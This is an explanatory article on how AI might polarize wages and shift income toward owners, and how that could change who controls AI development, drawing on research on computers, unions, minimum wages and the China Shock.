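# AI-Driven Wage Polarization and Control over AI Development

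## What is wage polarization, and why might it affect who controls AI?

Wage polarization is the decline of middle-paid work relative to both high-paid and low-paid work. Labor economists took up the idea in the 2000s while studying how computers had affected jobs and pay. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in it. Software that drafts contracts, writes code and answers customers may raise some people's pay, lower other people's, and send more income to the owners of the software and the machines it runs on. All of this could happen while most people remain employed.

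These changes in income may also affect who controls AI, because money, votes and the ability to withhold work all influence how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. The argument has many steps, and several of them could be wrong. Much of the confusion about it arises because people use "polarization", "inequality" and "the decline of labor" almost interchangeably, although they mean different things.

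### Five workers and one owner

Suppose an economy consists of a single private clinic. It employs a cleaner on $20,000 a year, a cook on $30,000, a bookkeeper on $40,000, a nurse on $50,000 and a software engineer on $70,000. Only the nurse and the engineer have degrees. A sixth person owns the clinic and keeps the $90,000 that remains after wages. Total income is $300,000.

Wage inequality is the broadest of the terms because it covers any measure of how far apart people's pay is. In this example, the engineer earns 3.5 times as much as the cleaner. For a whole country, economists often compare the pay of the worker at the 90th percentile, who earns more than 90 percent of workers, with that of the worker at the 10th. They also use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone receives the same amount, to 1, when one person receives everything.

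None of these measures shows what happened to wages in the middle. Writers on AI often say "wage polarization" when they mean only that wages at the top have pulled away from those at the bottom. For example, *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), a simulation of the Chinese labor market, reports greater wage polarization. Over five rounds of simulated AI shocks, the average wage of the top tenth rises from 247,000 to 379,000 yuan and that of the bottom tenth from 47,000 to 50,000. These figures show greater wage inequality, but whether the simulated wages also polarized depends on what happened to the workers in between.

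Detecting polarization in the strict sense requires measuring the upper and lower halves of the pay scale separately. *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* does this with two ratios, comparing the 90th percentile with the median (90/50) and the median with the 10th percentile (50/10). Wages polarize when the upper gap widens and the lower gap narrows. In the clinic, suppose the bookkeeper and the nurse each lose $5,000 while the cleaner and the engineer each gain $5,000. The engineer's pay goes from 1.75 to 2.14 times the bookkeeper's, and the bookkeeper's goes from 2.0 to 1.4 times the cleaner's. But the ratio of the engineer's pay to the cleaner's falls from 3.5 to 3.0, so wages can polarize while one common measure of inequality improves.

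Jobs can also polarize without any change in what each job pays. Goos and Manning (2007), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, used the term job polarization for rising shares of employment in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations. The clinic would fit their description if the bookkeeper took a second cleaning post at $20,000 and the nurse retrained as a second engineer at $70,000. All five would still have work and the wage bill would still be $210,000, but the two middle jobs would be gone. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that such shifts between occupations cannot by themselves explain wage changes, which is a good reason to measure job and wage polarization separately.

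The skill premium is the percentage by which the pay of more educated workers exceeds that of less educated workers. The clinic's two graduates average $60,000 and its other three workers $30,000, a premium of 100 percent. If each graduate gains $3,000 and each of the others loses $2,000, the premium rises to 125 percent. The bookkeeper's pay falls further behind the engineer's but rises slightly relative to the cleaner's, so this is not polarization.

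These changes all happen among workers, while the labor share compares workers as a group with owners. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to pay for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. The clinic's labor share is $210,000 out of $300,000, or 70 percent. Suppose new software lets the clinic treat more patients, its income rises to $350,000, and the owner keeps the whole increase. The labor share falls to 60 percent, even though no one's pay has fallen and the gaps between workers are unchanged.

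| Thousands of dollars a year | Start | Wages polarize | Skill premium rises | Labor share falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 20 | 25 | 18 | 20 |
| Cook | 30 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Bookkeeper | 40 | 35 | 38 | 40 |
| Nurse (degree) | 50 | 45 | 53 | 50 |
| Engineer (degree) | 70 | 75 | 73 | 70 |
| Owner | 90 | 90 | 90 | 140 |
| Engineer's pay ÷ bookkeeper's | 1.75 | 2.14 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Bookkeeper's pay ÷ cleaner's | 2.00 | 1.40 | 2.11 | 2.00 |
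| Skill premium | 100% | 100% | 125% | 100% |
| Labor share | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Using the software did not mean the owner had to keep the extra $50,000. Higher output per worker can also lead to higher wages, lower prices or shorter hours, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) attributes the outcome to competition, ownership, taxation, collective bargaining and workers' say over how employers use the technology. Some of these factors are themselves matters of power, which suggests that income and control may each affect the other.

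The labor share is harder to measure in practice than in the clinic example. The official US figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), counts benefits as well as wages but excludes farms, households and government. It stood at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Statisticians must also decide how to count the income of people who work in businesses they own, which mixes pay with a return on investment, as Mullin (2019) explains in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*. If the clinic's owner also manages it, and a hired manager would cost $30,000, a statistician could fairly put the starting labor share at 80 percent.

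Income is what a person receives over a period, while wealth is what that person owns at a given date, less debts. If buyers will pay ten times yearly profit for a clinic, a rise in profit from $90,000 to $140,000 increases the owner's wealth from $900,000 to $1.4 million. The owner can sell part of the clinic, borrow against it, or use the votes that come with owning it. Wages carry no votes, so a shift toward ownership affects control more directly than a shift among wages does.

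### Who has a say over AI

Control over AI development is the power to decide which AI systems companies build, how fast, for whom and under which rules. Much writing on AI risk is about whether humans will control the machines. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds the older political question of "who controls those who control the AI". At present, several groups do, each in a different way.

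Owners and lenders supply the money. A share in a company normally combines a right to part of the profits (cash-flow rights) with a right to vote on or make the company's decisions (control rights). Founders and lawyers can separate the two, so someone with a small claim on the profits can hold most of the votes. Lenders usually have no vote, but they can refuse to finance the next data center or attach conditions to the loan. Boards hire and dismiss the chief executive, and executives make most of the daily choices, such as which models to train, when to release them, and which customers to serve.

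Few people know how to train the most capable models, so a company that loses enough of them to a rival may have to change its plans. Some of these workers are also owners, which makes them hard to classify as either labor or capital. In *AI's economic reckoning*, a newsletter from July 2026, Guggenheim wrote that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or even billions.

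Governments regulate AI, buy it, subsidize it and restrict trade in the chips it needs. Their authority over large companies is limited. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) draws on a school of international relations in which transnational corporations wield power much as states do. Voters influence AI mostly through governments. According to research brought together in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), citizens want compensation for lost work but also have preferences about the pace and direction of technological change. It is unclear whether parties take up those preferences.

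Organised workers can strike, or bargain over how an employer uses AI. This usually gives them a say over AI in the workplace, but much less over which models a laboratory trains. People acting outside unions also have some leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) mentions boycotts and the choice of where to work.

Not everyone thinks that control over AI should be spread more widely. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which called for leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). One signatory, the economist Daron Acemoglu, argued that the industry's current focus amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work. A critic quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*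 (2026) was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it. But if policymakers don't steer AI, companies, their investors and their customers decide its direction.

### From wages to control

The argument that AI's effects on income will change who controls it has four links:

1. AI changes relative pay.
2. AI moves income from work to ownership.
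3. Changed incomes alter people's political influence and bargaining power.
4. That altered influence changes decisions about AI.

Economists often study the parts of this subject separately. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list income distribution and decision-making power as separate items among nine "grand challenges". This makes sense because evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. The links also do not form a strict sequence. The clinic's labor share fell without any change in relative pay, and either kind of change could have political effects without the other.

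Whether AI changes relative pay depends largely on how employers use it. AI can automate a task by doing it in place of a worker, or complement the worker by making them more productive at it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models one group of workers whom AI can replace perfectly and another whose work it complements. In the model, employers pay replaceable workers no more than the AI would cost, so those workers' wages fall as AI gets cheaper. While AI is spreading through the modelled economy, the pay gap depends on how productive AI is and how much of each kind of labor goes into making it, but not on how many workers are in each group. Moving people into complementary jobs therefore would not by itself close the gap. Real workers are rarely perfect substitutes for software, and AI might instead narrow pay gaps by helping the weakest performers most. To show that AI changes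 relative pay, researchers would need to find that one group's wages shift relative to another's where employers use AI heavily, but not in otherwise similar places. Faster work on a test task would not be enough, and neither would high AI exposure (the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that researchers observe it doing).

AI may shift income from workers to owners if machines and software earn what people used to earn. *AI and the Economy* (2026) identifies the likely recipients as the owners of AI systems, intellectual property and computing infrastructure. GovAI's *AI’s Impact on Income Inequality in the US* expects this shift to come somewhat later than a tilt in pay toward high earners, as systems become reliable enough to automate complex tasks. A fall in workers' share of national income would be consistent with this shift but could have other causes,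 such as weaker competition between firms. A fall concentrated in the firms or industries that adopted AI would be better evidence. It would also help to know who owns the assets. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes larger pools of capital from more concentrated power to decide how that capital is used. A pension fund with a million members, for example, may hold a large pool of capital without giving any member much power over its use.

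How a change in incomes affects political influence depends on whose incomes changed. When the clinic's wages polarize, the owner has no more money for politics than before, so any political effect has to come from the workers. The bookkeeper and the nurse might vote differently, or the engineer might use her new leverage to demand more. When the labor share falls instead, no worker loses pay, but the owner has another $50,000 a year that could go to campaigns or lobbyists. Workers may also lose bargaining power, the ability to win better terms because the other side would lose something without an agreement. Carvalho explores an extreme case, which he presents as a tail risk, in which owners no longer need workers and so lose their reason to support public education or an income for displaced workers.

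Losing income does not necessarily reduce workers' influence, though. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which it makes workers more dangerous to owners. A worker can stay at work for a wage *w*, or join a revolt that costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* if it succeeds. Joining is worthwhile when the chance of success is at least (*w* + *c*)/*b*. The model ties *b* to owners' income per worker, so *w*/*b* rises and falls with the ratio of labor income to capital income. In the clinic, that ratio drops from 210/90, about 2.3, to 210/140, or 1.5, when the owner keeps the gains from the new software. Wages are the same, but for a given cost, workers would now join a revolt with a lower chance of success.

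Each firm in the model ignores this danger when it automates, so firms together automate more than owners as a group would like. A government that represents the owners can respond by limiting automation, redistributing income or repressing revolt. Redistribution gets more expensive as automation advances, while repression costs a fixed proportion of output. Unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital, the government eventually chooses repression and then allows more automation than it would have under redistribution. A model like this can show that the capital share could coherently affect political conflict, and through it decisions about technology, but not that this is happening in any country.

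Showing that influence has changed would require evidence that officials, parties or employers became more responsive to people who grew rich from AI, or less responsive to people who lost income, and that the change in incomes was the reason. Large political donations by those who grew rich would show only that they are trying to gain influence.

Decisions about AI are the last step and probably the hardest to test. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) links AI's heavy capital needs to a stronger interest among technology companies in regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, but companies with that interest may not succeed. Showing that a change in the distribution of income affected control over AI would require a particular decision, such as a weakened bill, a delayed release, a canceled data center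 or a union contract that restricts automation, and good reason to think it would have gone differently under the old distribution. Some decisions might have gone the same way regardless. A founder with a majority of the votes had control before AI changed anyone's wages, and a government may promote AI for military reasons whatever happens to the labor share. Decisions about AI can also affect pay and ownership in turn, a feedback loop that worries Bell and Korinek (2023) in *AI’s Economic Peril*.

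## How did computers change wages before generative AI?

Employers used computers for decades before generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) arrived, and economists have argued for much of that time about how computers affected wages. The dispute bears on the first link between AI and control, which is whether a technology changes relative wages at all.

The number of American college graduates grew quickly from the 1960s on, which should have made them cheaper to hire. Yet by the late 1980s, their pay was further ahead of high school graduates' than at any time since at least 1963. The most popular explanation was skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones.

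### The race between education and technology

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, asked how much of these changes supply and demand could explain. They sorted about 1.4 million workers by sex, education and experience, then combined them into "college equivalents" and "high school equivalents". Workers with a few years of college counted partly toward each group.

The two groups can replace each other, but not perfectly. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one input replaces another. Let *S* and *U* be the amounts of college and high school labor, and *a* and *b* the productivity of each. A standard production function then gives output as

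Q = [(aS)^r + (bU)^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Suppose employers pay each group what its last hour of work adds to output. Dividing one group's contribution by the other's gives a wage ratio of (a/b)^r × (S/U)^(r − 1). Because r − 1 equals −1/s, taking logarithms produces the usual formula:

log(college wage ÷ high school wage) = ((s − 1)/s) × log(a/b) − (1/s) × log(S/U)

The left side is the skill premium written as a ratio, so a premium of 100 percent is a ratio of 2. The last term is supply, and more graduates mean a lower ratio. Technology enters through the productivity term. Technology that makes graduates more productive raises their relative pay when *s* is above 1 and lowers it when *s* is below 1. In the second case, employers need more high school workers to go with the graduates' extra output.

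If *s* = 1.4 and the relative supply of graduates doubles while technology stays the same, the log wage ratio falls by the log of 2 divided by 1.4, or 0.693 / 1.4 = 0.495. This multiplies the wage ratio by 0.61. If graduates started at twice the pay of other workers, as in the clinic, they would end at 1.22 times, and their premium would drop from 100 percent to 22 percent. To prevent the fall, technology would have to make graduates about 5.7 times as productive relative to other workers as they were before.

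Nobody can observe *a*/*b* directly, so Katz and Murphy assumed that relative demand for graduates grew at a constant rate and estimated the rest from 25 years of data. A 1 percent rise in relative supply went with a fall of about 0.71 percent in the wage ratio, which implies an *s* of about 1.41. Demand growth raised the ratio by about 3.3 percent a year, while supply growth of about 4.5 percent a year lowered it by 3.2 percent. These effects nearly canceled over the whole period, so the ratio changed mainly when supply grew faster or slower than average. Supply grew slowly until 1971, quickly in the 1970s and slowly again in the 1980s. Among workers with one to five years of experience, the college wage ratio was 1.61 in 1969, 1.44 in 1979 and 1.82 in 1987.

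Katz and Murphy were wary of their elasticity estimate because it rested on 25 yearly observations, each closely related to the one before. The straight-line trend also captures anything that steadily raised demand for graduates, including causes unrelated to computers. Their case for technology was indirect. Most of the shift toward graduates happened within narrowly defined industries, where employers hired relatively more graduates even as they became more expensive. Trade also raised relative demand for graduates, but too little to explain much of the shift.

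The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used the formula to explain the history of wages in the twentieth century, which they described as a race between education and technology. On their account, demand for educated workers had been rising for at least a century. According to Goldin and Katz (2012), in *Long run changes in US wage structure*, wage gaps narrowed for most of that time because the supply of skills grew faster than demand. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, extended the calculation to 2017 with a slightly higher elasticity of 1.62.

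| Average change per year, in log points (roughly percent) | 1939–1959 | 1959–1979 | 1979–1999 | 1999–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College wage ratio | −0.51 | 0.07 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| Relative supply of graduates | 2.63 | 3.51 | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| Implied relative demand | 1.80 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 2.28 |

Autor, Goldin and Katz compared 1979–2017 with the previous four decades and attributed 62 percent of the faster growth in the college wage premium to slower growth in the supply of graduates, and 38 percent to faster growth in demand for them. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, but those born in 1987 had only 1.1 more than those born in 1951. The demand row needs some caution because its values are calculated to make the wage and supply rows fit the formula. If weaker unions or a lower minimum wage widened the premium, the effect would be counted there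 as demand from technology.

In Katz and Murphy's own figures, the real weekly pay of young men with only a high school diploma fell by about 18 percent between 1979 and 1987. This does not fit the model, which predicts that if technology only makes graduates more productive, everyone's wage rises, because more output from graduates makes other people's work more valuable too.

The model of a race between education and technology also fit poorly at the bottom of the pay scale, because a single college premium leaves little room for middle and low wages to follow different paths. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2005), in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, found that the gap between the 90th percentile and the median widened steadily after 1980. The gap between the median and the 10th percentile widened sharply in the early 1980s and then stopped growing or shrank. Middle-paid workers generally had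 more schooling than low-paid workers, but they were no longer pulling further ahead. Acemoglu and Autor, in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, concluded that the race model explains many broad trends but falls short on several puzzles of recent decades, including the flat lower gap.

### Why the middle shrank

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) shifted attention from how much schooling a job required to what tasks the worker did. A computer follows instructions, so it can take over a task when someone can write down the rules. Bookkeeping calculations and many repetitive production-line tasks are routine in this sense. Cleaning a cluttered room is not, because people can't say exactly how they recognize and handle each object. Diagnosing a patient and managing a team aren't routine either, and cheaper information makes people who do such abstract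 work more productive.

Using the US government's descriptions of occupations from 1960 to 1998, Autor, Levy and Murnane found that industries that adopted computers faster also shifted faster from routine to abstract tasks. These shifts could account for about 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Their explanation kept much of the theory of skill-biased technical change but made a different prediction about the lowest-paid jobs, because routine jobs cluster in the middle of the pay scale and much of the work that computers could not do is poorly paid.

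Goos and Manning found this pattern of job polarization in Britain between 1975 and 1999, but wages did not polarize. The wage gap between the top and the middle grew, and so did the gap between the middle and the bottom. Goos and Manning estimated that the change in the mix of jobs could explain about half of the first increase and a third of the second.

Computers can either lower or raise wages in low-paid jobs. Clerks and machine operators who lose their jobs may look for work as cleaners or cooks, which pushes down pay in those occupations. But Autor and Dorn (2013) pointed out in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* that when machines make goods cheaper, people may spend more on restaurant meals, cleaning and personal care, which machines cannot easily supply. If that extra demand is strong enough, both the number of low-paid jobs and their pay rise.

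Autor and Dorn tested this by comparing 722 local labor markets in the United States. Places that began with more routine work adopted more computers between 1980 and 2005. In those places, more of the less educated workers also moved into service jobs, and earnings grew at both ends of the pay scale. Since such places might have differed in other ways, Autor and Dorn also predicted each area's routine work from its mix of industries in 1950, long before the personal computer. This is better evidence than two national trends that coincide, but it shows differences between places, not the effect of computers on the country as a whole.

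### When a machine takes over a task

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo built these ideas into a general task model, in which production is a set of tasks, each done by a type of worker or by a machine. In this model, automation takes work away from people, which the earlier formula could not express.

Suppose making a product takes ten tasks, with equal spending on each. People do eight and machines do two, so workers receive $80 million of $100 million in income. A company then finds a way to automate one of the workers' eight tasks. This has three effects, which overlap in practice.

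1. **Displacement.** People now do seven tasks out of ten. If income stayed at $100 million, workers would receive $70 million.
2. **Productivity.** The machine does the task more cheaply, so output grows, and with it the demand for the seven tasks that people still do. If income rises by 5 percent, workers receive 70 percent of $105 million, or $73.5 million. That is still less than they started with. Income would have to grow by more than 14 percent before they came out ahead.
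3. **New tasks.** Technology also creates work that did not exist before, as computers did for programmers and database managers. If a new task for people replaces one of the old machine tasks, workers are back to eight tasks out of ten and receive $84 million.

Automation's effect on wages depends heavily on how much it raises productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" when it is just cheap enough to replace workers but barely raises output. A so-so technology can hurt wages more than a highly productive one because its small productivity gain does little to offset the displacement of workers. Replacing workers with machines can also raise capital's share of income.

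Automation first hurts the workers who used to do the automated task. If only high school graduates did it, their wages can fall outright while those of college graduates rise. The displaced workers then compete for other tasks, which spreads some of the loss to workers whom machines haven't replaced. This would explain the losses of the young men whose pay fell in the 1980s.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. For each group, they estimated the share of its work that automation had taken over. The estimate was high if many of the group's members in 1980 did routine jobs in industries where labor's share of income later fell because of automation. They then compared these estimates with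 each group's wage growth from 1980 to 2016.

Groups that lost more tasks had much weaker wage growth, and this relationship accounted for between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure. The relationship held after controls for falling union membership, rising market power and other kinds of investment. The figure covers differences between the 500 groups, not the large differences in pay among people of the same age, sex and schooling. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation partly from a fall in labor's share of income, which can have other causes, so they checked the results against more direct signs, such as the use of robots and specialized software. Even with those checks, some of the estimated 50 to 70 percent could reflect other changes that affected the same workers in the same industries.

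### Computers or weaker unions?

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, thought the timing of the rise in US wage inequality did not fit the explanation in their title. Much of the rise came in the early 1980s, and inequality leveled off in the 1990s while computers kept improving and spreading. The fall in the real value of the minimum wage fit the dates more closely. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, and inflation reduced its value by more than a quarter. Card and DiNardo also noted that skill-biased technical change did not readily explain the narrowing pay gap between men and women.

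Autor, Katz and Kearney replied in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* by examining the two halves of the pay scale separately. Inequality seemed to level off in the 1990s only because the gap between low and middle earners had stopped growing, while the gap between middle and high earners kept widening. Most of the total increase was above the median, among people earning far too much for the minimum wage to affect them. The minimum wage was also correlated with the gap in the upper half, which it could hardly have caused, so they questioned whether its correlation with the gap in the lower half was causal.

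This is a good argument against the minimum wage as the complete explanation, but a weaker one against it as a partial explanation. Autor, Manning and Smith (2016) used more years of data in *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to US Wage Inequality over Three Decades* and found that a lower minimum wage did widen the gap between low and middle earners, though by substantially less than earlier research had suggested.

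Unions are harder to dismiss, because they raise pay well up the wage scale and can influence what nonunion employers offer. Supporters of the race between education and technology also use unions to explain changes the formula misses. The college premium fell much more in the 1940s than the formula predicts, which Autor, Goldin and Katz attribute to strong unions, scarce labor and government pressure on wages. They also cite union pay gains and minimum wage increases to explain why the premium kept falling in the late 1970s. In the early 1980s, the premium rose sharply, again faster than the formula predicts, as unions and the minimum wage weakened.

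In *Don't Blame the Robots*, a 2013 working paper from the Economic Policy Institute, Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt disputed the routine-task account. They pointed out that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since at least 1950, both in decades when inequality rose and in decades when it fell. If computers changed wages by changing the demand for occupations, relative pay should have risen in growing occupations. They found little or no such connection in the 1980s, 1990s or 2000s.

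EPI particularly criticized the claims about service jobs, which were central to Autor and Dorn's argument. It calculated that these jobs' share of total employment rose only 2.1 percentage points between 1979 and 2007, to less than 13 percent. Nearly all of their wage growth came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and their wages fell in the 2000s, when that share grew. This pattern looks more like displaced workers crowding into low-paid jobs than rising consumer demand for services.

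These findings make it unsafe to infer wage changes from a chart of growing and shrinking occupations, but they are weaker evidence against the task model. If software replaces the least experienced bookkeepers and the best ones keep their jobs, average pay in bookkeeping may rise even though demand for bookkeepers has fallen and those who left earn less elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid much of this problem by following groups defined by age and education, whatever jobs their members end up in.

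Mishel and his colleagues also doubted that there had been enough automation to explain inequality after 2000. According to EPI's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, growth in software investment fell from about 16 percent a year in 1995–2002 to 4 percent in 2007–2016, and productivity growth slowed as well. Slow productivity growth is weak evidence against automation, since so-so automation would displace workers without raising output much. The slowdown in software investment is harder to reconcile with the view that computers were changing work faster than ever. EPI also stresses that neither of the technology accounts explains the very rapid rise in pay among the top 1 percent, which has some importance for politics because large donors come from that group.

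The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Autor, Katz and Kearney rejected any explanation that relied on technology alone. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that employers have most reason to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. A union that wins high wages for routine work may therefore give the employer a reason to automate it, and the threat of automation may weaken the union. Because technology and institutions affect each other, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage and add them up.

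On the evidence so far, automation probably lowered the relative pay of people who did routine work by a good deal. Falling minimum wages added to inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution during the 1980s, and weaker unions probably added to inequality more widely. The claim that computers alone caused wage polarization is much less certain. Polarization in the strict sense, where low wages gain on middle wages while high wages pull away, fits the United States from the late 1980s through the 1990s better than it fits Britain or later years.

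### The college premium stalls

After about 2000, the US college premium nearly stopped growing. EPI measured its growth at 0.13 log points a year between 2000 and 2019, down from 1.00 in the two decades before. But wage inequality kept growing. The gap between the 95th percentile and the median widened by 1.00 log points a year, up from 0.76.

The wage premium for graduates hardly moved after 1999, even though growth in the supply of graduates slowed a little, which should have pushed the premium up. The formula therefore implies that growth in demand for graduates slowed by even more. Autor, Goldin and Katz call this slowdown in demand "puzzling" and date its start to the early 1990s, the decade in which the internet reached most offices. They acknowledge that a model with only two kinds of worker may not capture the effects of computers and robots.

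One explanation is that demand for high-level work weakened. In *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, first circulated in 2013, Beaudry, Green and Sand argued that employers needed many skilled people while they were building computer systems and reorganizing around them, and fewer once that work was done. Graduates then took less skilled jobs and pushed less educated workers into jobs that were lower still. Because both groups moved down, the wage premium for graduates would stay about the same. Employment figures give this some support. Growth in the best-paid occupations stalled between 1999 and 2007, and Autor later acknowledged that the U-shaped pattern of job growth had come to resemble "a downward ramp" (quoted by EPI), with the lowest-paid jobs growing fastest.

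Pay has also become more unequal among graduates. Autor, Goldin and Katz estimate that a year of study beyond a bachelor's degree was associated with about 14 percent higher pay in 2000 and 19 percent in 2017, while the increase for a year of college rose only from 13 to 15 percent. Rising returns to schooling explained 75 percent of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but 38 percent from 2000 to 2017. Most of the later growth was among people with similar education, especially graduates. A lawyer and an office administrator may both count as college workers in the formula, so averaging their pay hides most of what has happened to each.

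The premium fell after the pandemic. In *The Unexpected Compression*, Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) traced this to a worker shortage that let low-paid people, especially young ones without degrees, leave for better offers. Their pay rose quickly enough to undo a sizable part of the increase in US wage inequality since 1980. It rose because employers had lost some of their power to pay less than the work was worth, not because new technology had made these workers more productive.

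Demand for graduates began to slow three decades ago, and their wage premium was already falling before most employers had used a chatbot. Anyone who blames generative AI for a weak graduate job market therefore has to separate its effect from these earlier trends.

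## What did the China Shock do to incomes and votes?

The China Shock was a surge in Chinese manufacturing exports that began in the early 1990s, sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and leveled off around 2010. US imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, after adjusting for inflation. The surge affected some places far more than others, which makes it easier to separate its effect on incomes from the effects of other causes. Economists have followed the effects from factory jobs to household incomes, elections and trade policy, so it offers a test of whether economic losses change political decisions.

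Before this research, most economists expected the losses to be spread thinly across the country. If furniture factories closed in Hickory, North Carolina, the workers would find jobs in other industries or cities. Their arrival would slightly lower pay for less educated workers everywhere, and Hickory would suffer little more than other places.

### Measuring the shock

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested this expectation by comparing 722 local labor markets, each a group of counties linked by commuting, between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to Chinese competition from the industries it already had:

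exposure of area *i* = sum over industries *j* of (L_ij / L_i) × (ΔM_j / L_j)

Here L_ij is the number of people in area *i* who work in industry *j*, L_i is the total number of workers in the area, L_j is the total number of US workers in the industry, and ΔM_j is the growth in US imports from China of that industry's products. Suppose furniture imports rise by $10 billion and 500,000 Americans make furniture. Imports have then risen by $20,000 per furniture worker. A town where 10 percent of workers make furniture has an exposure of $2,000 per worker, and a town where 1 percent do has an exposure of $200.

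Imports also depend on American demand. When Americans buy more furniture, imports and domestic furniture jobs can rise together, which hides some of the harm from competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts import growth but should have no other connection to American jobs. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sold better in all eight, China had probably become better at making it. They also used each area's mix of industries from ten years earlier, in case employers had already changed their plans in anticipation of Chinese competition.

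The instrument could fail if a new technology weakened the same industries in every rich country and so drew in Chinese goods. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out. But their estimates changed little when they accounted for how much routine work each area did, and the areas that later faced the most Chinese competition had not shown the same pattern of factory job losses in the 1970s and 1980s.

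### Jobs, pay and benefits

For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age adults with manufacturing jobs fell by 0.6 percentage points. That $1,000 was roughly the difference between an area at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th between 2000 and 2007. Other local employers did not make up for the lost jobs. Few people moved away, and most of those who lost work became unemployed or stopped looking. The total employment rate fell by 1.1 points among adults who had never attended college and by 0.4 points among those who had.

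Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8 percent, with the decline occurring outside manufacturing. Factory pay showed no clear change, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first and dropped out of the average. Elsewhere in the local economy, former factory workers competed for jobs and had less to spend at local businesses. Pay fell by about the same percentage for workers with and without college, so the skill premium changed little among people who still had jobs. The shock increased inequality mainly by putting less educated people out of work. Studies of AI that look only at employed people's wages would miss this kind of harm.

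Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. The same $1,000 of exposure reduced yearly household earnings by $549 per working-age adult and raised benefits by $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports, contributed 23 cents of the $58. Disability insurance, which Congress did not design to help these workers, contributed $8.40.

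Autor and colleagues attributed the loss of about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to China's growing ability to export. The better-known estimate of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs covers all industries from 1999 to 2011 and comes from Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*. They first compared manufacturing industries nationwide and found that Chinese competition had directly eliminated 560,000 jobs. Including the effects on suppliers, since a closed steel mill stops buying iron ore, raised the loss to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy.

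The 2.4 million figure comes from a separate comparison of local labor markets, which also captures lower spending by people who lost work and any new jobs that other local employers created. It leaves out effects on suppliers in other regions and changes in spending and hiring that affected the whole country. Both 2.0 million and 2.4 million are therefore incomplete estimates of the same loss. Their closeness is somewhat reassuring, but the true loss could be larger than 2.4 million.

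### Places recovered, but most of the workers did not

In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the exposed areas still had lower factory employment, total employment rates and income per person than less exposed areas in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in Chinese competition had leveled off. Places with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst.

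This comparison could not show what had happened to the original workers, because an area's population changes. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) instead used government records that followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. After 2010, exposed areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in manufacturing. Many of the new jobs were in shops, hotels, schools and medical services, which pay relatively little. Young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs filled almost all of the new jobs.

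People who worked in manufacturing at the start were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to leave employment or take lower-paid work. They were also less likely to take a job in another area, and on average they never fully recovered their lost earnings. The losses were worst for those with no college education and low pay to begin with.

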